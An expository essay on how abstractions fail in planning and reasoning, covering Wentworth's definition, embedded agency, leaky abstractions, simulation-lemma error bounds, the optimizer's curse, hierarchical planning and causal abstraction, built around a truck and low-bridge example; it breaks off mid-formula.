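# What happens to reasoning and planning when abstractions break down

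## What an abstraction is and how one breaks down

An abstraction is a description that discards information about a system but still answers some questions about it reliably. A street map is an abstraction, and so is the word "tennis". Anything that plans, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, relies on abstractions because it cannot hold the full detail of the world. An abstraction breaks down when a detail it leaves out starts to affect the answers. Predictions then go wrong, and the plans that rest on them fail. Philosophers, programmers and artificial intelligence researchers have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names.

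### Discarding information and keeping answers

The definition comes from *What is Abstraction?* (2019) by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. He starts with two models of the same thing, a detailed ground model and an abstract model that contains less information, but still enough to reliably answer a chosen class of questions, which he calls queries.

The ground model of a box of gas lists every molecule, the forces between molecules and a probability distribution over their starting positions. To answer questions about large-scale measurements such as pressure, the abstract model of an ideal gas needs only the temperature T, the number of particles N and the volume V, which fix the pressure through p = NkT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. These three numbers replace billions upon billions, provided the gas starts out close to equilibrium. On a computer chip, the ground model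 of a NAND gate (a circuit whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1) consists of transistors, wires and continuous voltages, while the abstract model has only zeros and ones. A street map of New York omits potholes, water mains and the width of the streets, but it is still enough to answer questions about distance and which places connect.

Wentworth admits that the definition is too easy to satisfy, because for any map and any territory, someone could collect the questions the map happens to get right and call those its class. *Public Static* (2020) therefore adds the requirement that the user have an efficient way to tell which questions the abstract model can answer, without working each one out in the ground model. The proposed test is based on a kind of distance. When many noisy intermediaries lie between a thing X and a far-off thing Y, the noise wipes out the fine detail of X,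 and only a summary f(X) gets through. Then P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), meaning that once the summary is known, the rest of X doesn't help predict Y. This is why an astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat the other stars as points. The test suits stars and circuits better than it suits a truck driver, because the detail that matters most to the driver may be close by, such as a steel beam just above the cab.

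An abstract model's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which its errors stay small enough for its user to accept. The model breaks down when its errors exceed that limit because it left out something that now matters. Whether a model is valid or has broken down therefore depends on the user. For example, a map that is good enough for a cyclist may be useless to someone moving a crane.

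### Why a planner cannot carry the whole world

A planner inside the world cannot avoid the problem by planning with the ground model itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it is. A complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as Emmy herself, so she has to use a coarser model. Demski and Garrabrant call agents in her position embedded.

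Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) makes the same point using maps. A map smaller than its territory has to leave out information, unless the territory is so symmetrical that it can be compressed without loss. Wentworth doubts that most real systems are that symmetrical.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give the argument a mathematical form in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a finite machine running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules and can carry out any computation. They prove that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its own internal state, so some patterns of behaviour will be beyond its capacity however large its builders make it. The proof does not establish which details a given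 agent will lack, or whether the agent will ever need them.

A planner needs abstractions even if, as some researchers expect, larger models will approximate the function that produces reality more and more closely. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this expectation about scale, known as the Platonic representation hypothesis, with Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, which holds that agents are often orders of magnitude smaller than their environments.

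### A map without bridge heights

Suppose a firm delivers parcels in vans 2.5 metres tall. It plans routes on a street map that shows roads, junctions, distances and driving times, but not bridge heights. The lowest bridge in town has a clearance of 3.2 metres, so for years the vans can drive every route planned on the map. Then the firm buys a truck 3.8 metres tall. Although neither the town nor the map has changed, some of the shortest routes now go under a bridge that is too low for the truck.

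Network Rail's *A vehicle hits a rail bridge every five hours* (2025) reports 1,666 strikes on British rail bridges in the year to March 2025, which cost about £12 million in delays and cancellations. When a truck hit a low bridge in Glenville, New York, the driver blamed the GPS, and the state's transportation department agreed that most consumer navigation apps have no record of a vehicle's height, according to CDLLife's *New York State DOT says semi truck driver was following GPS*. *Website Navigation Systems Webinar*, an older briefing for truck and bus drivers, reports 255 bridge strikes a year in New York State and cites an estimate by local police agencies that basic navigation systems caused as many as 80 percent of them. That figure is an upper limit, and missing height data can't fully explain the problem, since vehicles struck one bridge in Grantham, England, 18 times in a year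 despite prominent warning signs. Even so, a New York bill described in the trucking magazine Land Line would require navigation systems to display bridge heights.

Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, quote the philosopher Roman Frigg, who distinguishes abstraction from idealisation. Abstraction omits a property and leaves a description that is true as far as it goes, while idealisation distorts a property and so asserts something untrue. Planning blurs this distinction. The map only omits clearance heights, but computing a route from it means treating every road as passable, which is untrue for the truck.

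John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had described this step decades earlier in *Circumscription* (1980), which begins with what he called the qualification problem. A rowboat will get you across a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other, and if many other conditions hold. Nobody can list all the conditions, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy proposed letting a program conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If those facts don't imply a missing oar or any other obstacle, the program concludes that the boat is usable. A new fact, such as a leak in the boat, can overturn that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic extra premises never remove a conclusion. The conjecture is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A route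 planner without bridge heights relies on the same kind of conjecture when it treats every road in town as passable.

Programmers know the problem from Joel Spolsky's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). Spolsky's main example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers messages whole and in order over a network that may lose or scramble them. A programmer can ignore the network until it is overloaded and everything slows down, or until a cable breaks. Spolsky concludes that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." This is a generalisation from experience, and some abstractions in mathematics and programming don't leak, such as a function whose inner workings affect the rest of a program only through its inputs and outputs. But an abstraction can hold for one question and leak for another. Spolsky mentions logically equivalent database queries that return the same results,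 though some run thousands of times faster than others.

### Planning and learning in symbols

Researchers usually write a planning problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (at the Mill Street junction, six parcels aboard) and picks an action a (turn left). It receives a reward r, a number that scores the step, and arrives in a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it:

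V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as the same reward now. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable.

An abstraction is a function φ that maps each ground state s to a coarser state φ(s). The delivery firm's φ keeps the junction and the parcels but drops the vehicle's height. This did no harm when the vehicles were all vans. Now "van at the bridge" and "truck at the bridge" have the same φ(s), but the action "drive on" leads to a different place from each, so no single transition probability in the abstract model can be right for both.

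Agents also revise their beliefs. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability P(h) for each hypothesis h, and after evidence e moves to

P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e).

Suppose that a navigation program has two hypotheses about the road ahead, clear with probability 0.9 and congested with probability 0.1. The truck then stands still for ten minutes, which would happen 1 percent of the time on a clear road and 30 percent of the time on a congested one. The new probability of congestion is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.009), or about 0.77. The arithmetic is correct, but the truck has stopped because the bridge ahead is too low for it. The program gave that explanation no prior probability, so no evidence can raise it. This is called misspecification, which means that the true process is not among the hypotheses the agent can represent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) finds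 the same problem even for an idealised Bayesian agent if its world contains others like it. McCarthy had a similar reason for doubting that probabilities would solve the qualification problem. People first picture a normal river crossing, and a sea monster is usually never among the possibilities to which they assign probabilities.

### Five causes of breakdown

By definition, every breakdown takes the planner outside the domain of validity. In the simplest case, an outside condition moves beyond the range where the model works. The map's driving times are based on ordinary weather, and in an ice storm the twelve-minute road takes forty minutes for vans and trucks alike. The gas formula can fail in the same way, because a gas far from equilibrium may have no single temperature to put into it.

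The new truck illustrates a different problem, in which a feature that had always been constant starts to vary. The firm's vehicles used to be all the same height, so its delivery records could not show that height mattered, and ten more years of van records would not have helped. Height can also vary without a new vehicle. The structures adviser at National Highways, which runs England's main roads, told Network Rail that two-thirds of the strikes on National Highways' bridges involve loads on open trailers. On an open trailer, the height can change from one load to the next.

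An action can also split what the model treats as one thing. Suppose one of the town's bridges is an arch, with 4.2 metres of clearance over the middle of the road and 3.4 metres at the kerb. A single line on the map describes the road well enough while truck drivers keep to the middle. But when a driver pulls over to let an ambulance by, the truck enters a part of the road where the clearance is lower, though the map treats "driving down Mill Street" as one item. Wentworth's example in *Public Static* is the theory of fluids, which describes each small cell of fluid by a few overall quantities. Nobody expects that description to hold if someone pushes all the molecules of a cell into one corner.

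Sometimes an abstraction breaks down because a new kind of object appears. Suppose the town installs bollards that rise out of the road at eleven and sink back at four. The map records only whether a road exists, so it can't describe one that is closed for part of the day. Bridge heights could be added to the map as one more number per bridge, but the bollards require a change of ontology, the set of objects, states and properties that an agent uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal has no clear meaning in the new ontology, the result is an ontological crisis.

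Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. If enough drivers follow a traffic map to a quiet road, the road fills up. In Demski and Garrabrant's harsher example, a cartographer maps the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. Adding detail to the map doesn't help, because any map the builders see will be wrong. Wentworth suggests randomising, so that the traffic map sends drivers down several routes and its forecast could hold, but concedes that nobody has yet defined the rules of the game this would involve.

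The causes of a breakdown can combine. For example, packed snow raises the road surface, so a bridge that the truck cleared in October is too low in January.

### Noise, visible breakdown and silent breakdown

An abstraction can give a wrong answer without breaking down. Wentworth's logic gate treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero, and noise in the wires will rarely be large enough to produce a wrong output. A designer can allow for such errors, as a dispatcher allows for a twelve-minute drive that takes fourteen. They are ordinary noise as long as they stay within what the user has agreed to tolerate. In a breakdown, the errors exceed that tolerance, and they recur whenever the discarded detail that causes them is present. The truck will fail at the same bridge on Monday and on Tuesday. A single failure is often not enough to distinguish a breakdown from ordinary noise.

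Some breakdowns are easy to notice, as when Spolsky's overloaded network slows everything down. A breakdown is silent when it produces no signal that the agent treats as an error. Spolsky describes users whose home directories, which held their mail-forwarding files, were on a remote disk that the system treated as local. The disk's server went down while new mail was arriving, the system couldn't find the forwarding files, and a few messages disappeared. Because a missing forwarding file is normal, the mail program had no reason to treat it as an error.

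The signal may well exist. Space Daily's *A driver hauling an excavator struck more than a dozen overpasses* (2026) reports that the driver covered 60 miles of the New York State Thruway and realised the damage only when troopers flagged him down. Network Rail is now testing cameras and impact sensors on the Grantham bridge that let engineers assess it within seconds of a strike. Those alerts go to the railway and don't update the driver's map. As the truck waits at the low bridge, each extra minute makes congestion look more likely, and the navigation program keeps showing the same route.

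## How much a plan loses when the model is wrong

A plan based on a wrong model can lose nothing or almost everything. If the delivery firm's map has the wrong driving times for a town its trucks never visit, deliveries are unaffected, but one low bridge missing from the map can stop a truck for good. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have proved upper limits on the loss. These limits are useful only when the model's errors are small in every state, and when an abstraction breaks down, the errors are often very large in a few states.

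### The simulation lemma

The best-known limit compares the true Markov decision process with the agent's model of it, which has the same states and actions. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the model's expected reward is off by at most ε_R, and the errors in its next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T. For example, a van may reach the next junction 99 percent of the time and get stuck 1 percent of the time, while in the model it always gets through. Both probabilities are off by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02. Half of ε_T, here 1 percent, is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states.

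The simulation lemma limits how far the value of any policy π in the model, V̂^π, can be from its true value V^π:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted number of steps, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A reward error can recur at each of those steps. A transition error can cause a larger loss because it puts the agent in the wrong state, which may affect every later reward. The formula therefore divides the transition error by (1 − γ) twice.

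Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in a different form in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, and later researchers derived the shorter formula above. Kearns and Singh wanted to know how many times a learning program must visit a state before it can rely on its model of that state. For a process with N states, a horizon of T steps and a largest possible return G, they proved that the model's values come within ε of the true ones if every reward and probability in the model is accurate to the order of (ε/(NTG))². Halving the tolerated error requires rewards and probabilities four times as accurate, and about 16 times as many visits to each state.

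### Why the older bound overcounts

That formula can give absurd answers. With γ = 0.99 and perfectly known rewards, no policy can be worth more than 100, yet a model that misplaces 5 percent of the probability gets an error bound of 495. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced it with

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

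| ε_T | Probability misplaced per step | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The two bounds nearly agree for tiny errors, and Lobel and Parr show that the older one is the best straight-line approximation to theirs near zero. The bounds differ for larger errors because the older proof counts the same probability more than once.

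Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap between the true process and the model. For each state, they take the smaller of the two probabilities of being there, then add these up. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. If the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability per step, the overlap is still at least about 37 percent after 100 steps and 13 percent after 200. The older proof in effect adds a fresh 1 percent at every step, even though probability that is already misplaced can't be misplaced again, so its total reaches 100 percent after 100 steps and 200 percent after 200.

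A two-state example proves that no smaller bound is possible. In one process, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a total value of 100. In the other, each step carries a 1 percent risk of moving permanently to a state with no reward, which reduces the value to 50.3. The difference between the two values is exactly Lobel and Parr's bound. If the safe process is the model and the risky one is the world, the planner's estimate is almost twice the true value.

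Model errors affect shorter plans less. Lobel and Parr also give a version of their bound without discounting, for plans of fixed length. If the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step, the predicted value of a ten-step plan can be off by about 0.44 out of a possible 10, and that of a 100-step plan by about 36.6 out of 100.

### From a wrong forecast to a wrong plan

The simulation lemma bounds how much a single policy's value can differ between two processes. A planner uses the model to pick the policy with the highest estimated value, and its choice can lose up to twice that bound. Suppose the bound is 10. The best route is worth 60, but the model's estimate is 50. Another is worth 41, and its estimate is 51. Both estimates are within the bound, but the planner picks the worse route and loses 19. In general, the model can underestimate the best policy and overestimate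 the chosen one, each by the full bound, and the two errors add up.

Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees little once it is doubled. At γ = 0.99, with 1 percent of the probability misplaced at each step, the doubled bound is about 99.5, and the most any plan could lose is 100.

### Merging similar states

An abstraction that merges states introduces errors of its own. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out what they can cost. They use Q*(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Their abstraction may merge two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent computes the best policy for the merged states and follows it in the ground model, it loses at most

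2ε / (1 − γ)²

The proof first shows that merging shifts the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in the abstract model can therefore be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount, as with the two routes. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step, which adds the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε, which exceeds the maximum value of 100 when ε is above 0.005.

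Abel and colleagues also tried merging states in five small problems with γ = 0.95. In a grid of 40 states where the agent only needs to move up, all states in a row have the same optimal values, so an exact abstraction needs only ten states and loses nothing. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical values, and performance declined smoothly as ε grew. A taxi that has to pick up passengers and take them to their destinations lost nothing until ε reached somewhere between 0.02 and 0.025, and then its performance fell abruptly. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) attributes this abrupt fall to the task having a goal. Once merging discards something the taxi needs to know to reach the goal, the taxi earns no reward, whereas the random problem has many policies that are nearly as good as the best.

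A taxi on a long straight street shows how abrupt the loss can be. The taxi earns a single reward of 1 on reaching a depot in the middle. From 30 junctions away, with γ = 0.95, that reward is worth 0.215. Driving one junction in the wrong direction and back takes two extra steps, which lowers the value by 0.021 to 0.194. An abstraction with ε = 0.021 may therefore merge the junctions 30 west and 30 east of the depot. The taxi must then take the same action at both, say "drive east", and if it starts 30 junctions east of the depot, it never arrives. With ε = 0.020, the two junctions stay separate and it does arrive. The difference in Q* was small because Q* is calculated as if the taxi corrects its mistake at the next step, but the merged policy repeats the mistake.

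This is consistent with the bound, which at γ = 0.95 exceeds the maximum value once ε passes 0.025. But it means a designer who gradually increases ε and sees no loss can't assume the next increase will be harmless.

An agent has to solve the problem to compute Q*, and Abel and colleagues did so before merging any states. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions avoids this, but the bound on the loss then also grows with the number of abstract states. Abel and colleagues first published this second bound with (1 − γ)³ in the denominator. According to Abel's thesis, other researchers later found a mistake in the proof and improved the denominator to (1 − γ)², which makes the bound a hundred times smaller at γ = 0.99.

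### When one error is large

The formulas in all these results use the largest error anywhere in the model. In the model, the truck at the low bridge reaches the far side with probability 1, but the true probability is 0. This one error makes ε_T equal to 2, its highest possible value, and raises Lobel and Parr's bound to 99 out of 100, even though the map is right about every other road.

Newer work on learned models makes the same assumption. In "training in imagination", a program improves its policy on trajectories that a learned model generates, without consulting the real environment during the update. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the damage done by errors in predicted rewards, ε_rew, from the damage done by errors in predicted next states, ε_dyn. For processes without randomness, the policy's value in the model differs from its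 true value by at most

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_dyn / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))

The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the chosen action can change when the state changes slightly. The bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1, so that small deviations, after discounting, shrink from step to step. The bound loosens quickly as this value approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.5, raising L_f from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the multiplier on ε_dyn from about 42 to about 245. A low bridge violates the assumption that small changes in state have limited effects, because increasing a truck's height from 3.19 to 3.21 metres stops it from passing under a clearance of 3.2 metres.

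Timor and colleagues tested their bound on 525 combinations of a process, a policy and a flawed model. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual error. In the most extreme cases, the error reached 99.9 percent of the bound, so we can't safely assume that it will be much smaller. They also prove that random noise in the reward model averages out over many trajectories, but systematic bias does not.

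How much a particular policy loses depends on where it goes. Jamieson, in *CSE 542*, a set of lecture slides, writes the simulation lemma as an exact equation for the case where the rewards are known:

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P − P̂)V^π

The term (P − P̂)V^π is the amount by which the model misjudges the value of the next state, for each state and action. The inverse matrix weights each error by how often the policy visits that state and action in the model, with later visits counting for less, so an error has zero weight if the policy never visits it. A few large errors on little-used roads can still matter, because planners choose the route that looks best and a large error can make a route look best. Such errors would seldom matter if planners chose routes at random.

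### The optimiser's curse

A planner that maximises predicted value tends to pick options whose value the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. In a version of their simplest example, a planner chooses between two routes that both really take 30 minutes. The estimate for each route is equally likely to be 25 or 35 minutes, independently of the other, so each is right on average. The planner picks the route with the lower estimate, which is 25 minutes unless both are 35, as happens a quarter of the time. The chosen route's estimate therefore averages 27.5 minutes, but the drive still takes 30. With ten such routes, at least one estimate is 25 in all but about one case in a thousand, so the drive almost always takes five minutes longer than predicted.

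Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good options whose estimates have normally distributed errors. On average, the planner overestimates the option it picks by 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten. With a thousand options, which is not many for a route planner, it overestimates by about 3.2.

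The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best, and write v̂ for estimates and v for true values. Then

v̂_{i*} − v_{i*} ≥ v̂_{i*} − v_{i′} ≥ v̂_{i′} − v_{i′}

The first inequality holds because i′ has the highest true value, and the second because i* has the highest estimate. If each estimate is right on average, the last expression averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

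The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option is clearly the best, but Smith and Winkler at first overstated how much weaker. They reported an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation and raises the figure to 0.54. The planner picks the best of these options 73 percent of the time. Errors that all the options share do less harm. For example, a map whose driving times are all 10 percent too short still ranks the routes correctly.

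These calculations treat errors as noise that is as likely to make an option look better as worse. Leaving out an obstacle is worse, because it can only make a plan look better than it is. Suppose the truck has 20 possible routes. The map is right about 19 of them, which take between 30 and 40 minutes, but it also shows a 22-minute route under the low bridge, where the truck can't pass. The planner picks that route every time because it looks fastest, even though the map is right about 95 percent of the routes. A planner that searches inside a learned model can go wrong in the same way if the model overestimates the value of even a few states.

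Smith and Winkler recommend treating high estimates with scepticism by combining every estimate with a prior and ranking the options by the results. If the prior is right, this removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that the planner may have no good source for the probabilities. The adjustment also wouldn't keep the truck away from the bridge. If the planner moves every estimate halfway towards an average of 35 minutes, the route under the bridge goes from 22 minutes to 28.5, which is still shorter than the other routes, at 32.5 to 37.5 minutes.

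### Options that look worse than they are

A planner tries the options its model overrates and may learn from the results, but it may never try the options its model underrates. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a business that plans with a simulator fitted to past data while the real system slowly changes. One example is a store that sells out and so doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more.

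If the change is small, the loss from following the simulator's plan is at most proportional to the change per period, and it grows with the number of periods. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss grows with the square of the number of periods if the change affects only an action that the plan never uses. For example, if a larger order becomes worth £1 more each week relative to the usual one, the store forgoes £1 in the first week and £2 in the second, for a total of £55 after ten weeks and £210 after twenty. Refitting the simulator to the store's own sales doesn't help, because those sales include no larger orders.

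The store could try a larger order, but if demand hasn't changed, the attempt wastes money. Parikh and colleagues compared several strategies on a simulated fleet of vending machines. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the simulator's original plan by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at only a few machines, just continuing to refit the simulator worked best. When demand had shifted at many machines, deliberate experiments on a sample of them worked best in most scenarios.

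### Abstract plans with no concrete version

Many planning programs describe each action as an operator with preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which hold after it. They don't use probabilities or values. A common way to simplify planning with these operators is to drop some of the preconditions. The planner first finds a plan that ignores them, then inserts more operators between the steps until every dropped precondition holds.

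*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) identifies the condition under which a planner never has to discard an abstract plan and look for another. An abstraction has the property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can refine every abstract plan into a concrete one.

It is easy to construct a case where the property fails. The truck has to take a generator from the depot to the hospital. The operator "drive down Mill Street" requires the truck to be at the depot and less than 3.2 metres tall. "Drive round the ring road" requires it to be at the depot with a permit, which the operator "get permit" supplies. The abstract model drops both the height and the permit, so both roads look open, and the planner settles on the shorter one:

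1. Load the generator.
2. Drive down Mill Street.
3. Unload the generator.

To refine this plan, the planner needs an operator that makes the truck less than 3.2 metres tall. No such operator exists, so the abstract plan has no concrete version, even though the problem can be solved by taking the ring road. Dropping the permit precondition did no harm, because the planner can insert "get permit" before the drive. A precondition is safe to drop if the agent can always satisfy it when the plan needs it.

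The planner then has to go back and try another abstract plan. It will eventually find a concrete plan if there is one, because removing details from a working plan leaves a valid abstract plan. But the search may be slow. Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* models how much searching the planner must do using p, the probability that a plan at one level of abstraction has a refinement at the next. If p is 0.9 and the planner has to refine its plan five times, it reaches a concrete plan without backtracking only 59 percent of the time. Earlier experiments with two planners, ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, showed that abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans were refinable, and sometimes slowed it down when they weren't.

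Even an abstraction with the downward refinement property can produce plans far longer than necessary. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) constructed a family of problems with two possible abstraction hierarchies. Both have the property, and they differ only in the order in which they restore neighbouring details. For a problem with 20 details, one hierarchy leads to a plan of 20 steps. The other leads to a plan of at least 2,046 steps, because each pair of details it restores roughly doubles the planner's work. ALPINE and HIGHPOINT, two programs that build such hierarchies automatically, have no way to select the better one. An ordinary planner with a standard heuristic and no abstraction solves these problems quickly. The problems are artificial, though, and the result doesn't show how often abstraction lengthens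 plans this much in practice.

When refinement fails, the planner learns of the problem before the truck leaves the depot. A method called counterexample-guided refinement also uses the failure to help decide which detail to restore. Both require the detailed model to include the height of the bridge. If neither model includes it, refinement succeeds, and the problem is discovered only when the truck reaches Mill Street.

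## Why an abstraction that predicts well can fail under action

The fuel gauge in a delivery van predicts how far the van can go. A driver who sees the needle at full can expect to finish the round, but pushing the needle to full doesn't add fuel. The gauge is a good abstraction for predicting the van's range but useless for changing it. A planner needs to know what will happen when it changes something, and it can't learn that from a record of accurate predictions alone.

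Statisticians use different notation for observing a variable and setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. When someone sets a variable, or intervenes on it, its usual causes no longer determine its value. For example, if someone holds the needle of a fuel gauge in place, the fuel level no longer determines the needle's position.

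The needle fails because moving it doesn't change the van's range. But a variable can fail even when all of its components affect the outcome.

### Raising total cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who measure total cholesterol without knowing that it consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The example uses invented numbers, with HDL high in 20 percent of people and LDL, independently, high in 40 percent.

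| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

A doctor who knows only the total can still make good predictions. Among people with a Medium total, the risk is (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44, or about 61 percent. That figure will hold for the next thousand patients if the mix of people stays the same.

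Now suppose the doctor raises a patient's total from Low to Medium. A diet that does this by raising LDL increases the risk from 40 to 80 percent, while one that raises HDL reduces it to 10 percent. Neither diet results in a risk of 61 percent. Setting the total to Medium has no single effect because it doesn't specify which component to raise. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

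A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the diet it tested happened to raise HDL, the trial would find a risk of 10 percent at a Medium total, and nothing in the data would show that another diet could have led to 80 percent. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives this explanation for why some real experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease while others found the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that an honest answer would be the whole range of possible effects, or simply "can't tell".

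The same manipulation can be ambiguous for one question and not for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and is 30 percent when the total is Medium. But the example also includes another disease, which HDL causes. Its probability is 90 percent if the doctor raises the total through HDL and 20 percent if through LDL.

### Two routes to the same answer

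Rubenstein and colleagues developed a general test for the problem. In their causal models, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes and outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

The test needs two maps between the ground model and the abstract model. The first, τ, turns each ground state into an abstract state, for example by adding HDL and LDL. The second, ω, turns each ground intervention into an abstract one, so that "make HDL high and LDL low" becomes "set the total to Medium". There are then two ways to get from a ground intervention i to an abstract result:

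1. Carry out i in the ground model, then apply τ to the outcome.
2. Apply ω to i, then carry out ω(i) in the abstract model.

The abstract model is an exact transformation of the ground model if both routes lead to the same probabilities for every intervention under consideration:

τ(P_ground^do(i)) = P_abstract^do(ω(i))

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to preserve order, so that if one ground intervention adds a step to another, the same is true of their abstract versions. Total cholesterol fails the test because two different ground interventions both become "set the total to Medium". The first route gives a risk of 10 percent for one and 80 percent for the other, but the second route gives the same risk for both, so it can't match the first route in both cases.

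Some totals and averages still predict correctly when someone acts on them. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the average of a group of causes can replace the individual causes if each has the same total effect. For example, a warehouse manager can plan with total staff hours if every worker packs 20 parcels an hour. If one worker packs 30 and another packs 10, eight extra hours could add 240 parcels or 80, depending on who works them.

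In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) found this definition too permissive. If the only intervention considered is to do nothing, two completely unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the two routes to agree in every outside situation, and derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. They also require every abstract state to correspond to at least one ground state.

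In one of their examples, 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The abstract model keeps only the winner and each group's total yes votes. It works for interventions on the advertisements, but it has no counterpart for an intervention that makes one person vote yes. That intervention leaves the group's total anywhere from 1 to 33, while an abstract intervention can only fix the total or leave it free to range from 0 to 33.

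Another example describes an object by its kinetic and potential energy and discards its mass, speed and height. If someone sets only the mass, any combination of energies is still possible, because speed and height can vary. The derived ω therefore treats setting the mass as doing nothing. But for an object at a given speed and height, doubling the mass doubles both energies. The abstraction works if the only permitted intervention is to set mass, speed and height together.

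An abstract model is therefore valid only for a particular set of actions. If the campaign learns how to win over individual voters, the model can stop being valid even though the voters themselves haven't changed. Newer work on learning abstractions from data has the same limit. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines consistency relative to a given set of interventions, so an abstraction that passes on that set may fail outside it. The standard case in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) is much more demanding, because the abstraction must cover every possible setting of the abstract variables.

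An abstraction can pass the test and still mispredict the effects of real actions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a ground model that correctly predicts the effects of actions and a formally correct abstraction of it that doesn't. The test only compares the two models, so someone still has to decide which real actions count as "setting X to x". The paper argues that under existing definitions, an abstraction that preserves correct predictions about actions does so by coincidence.

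### Worst-case and average error

Few abstractions outside mathematics and computing pass an exact test. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far apart the two routes end up. If u is the outside situation and d is a distance between abstract states, the error is

max over i and u of d(τ(M_ground(u, i)), M_abstract(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

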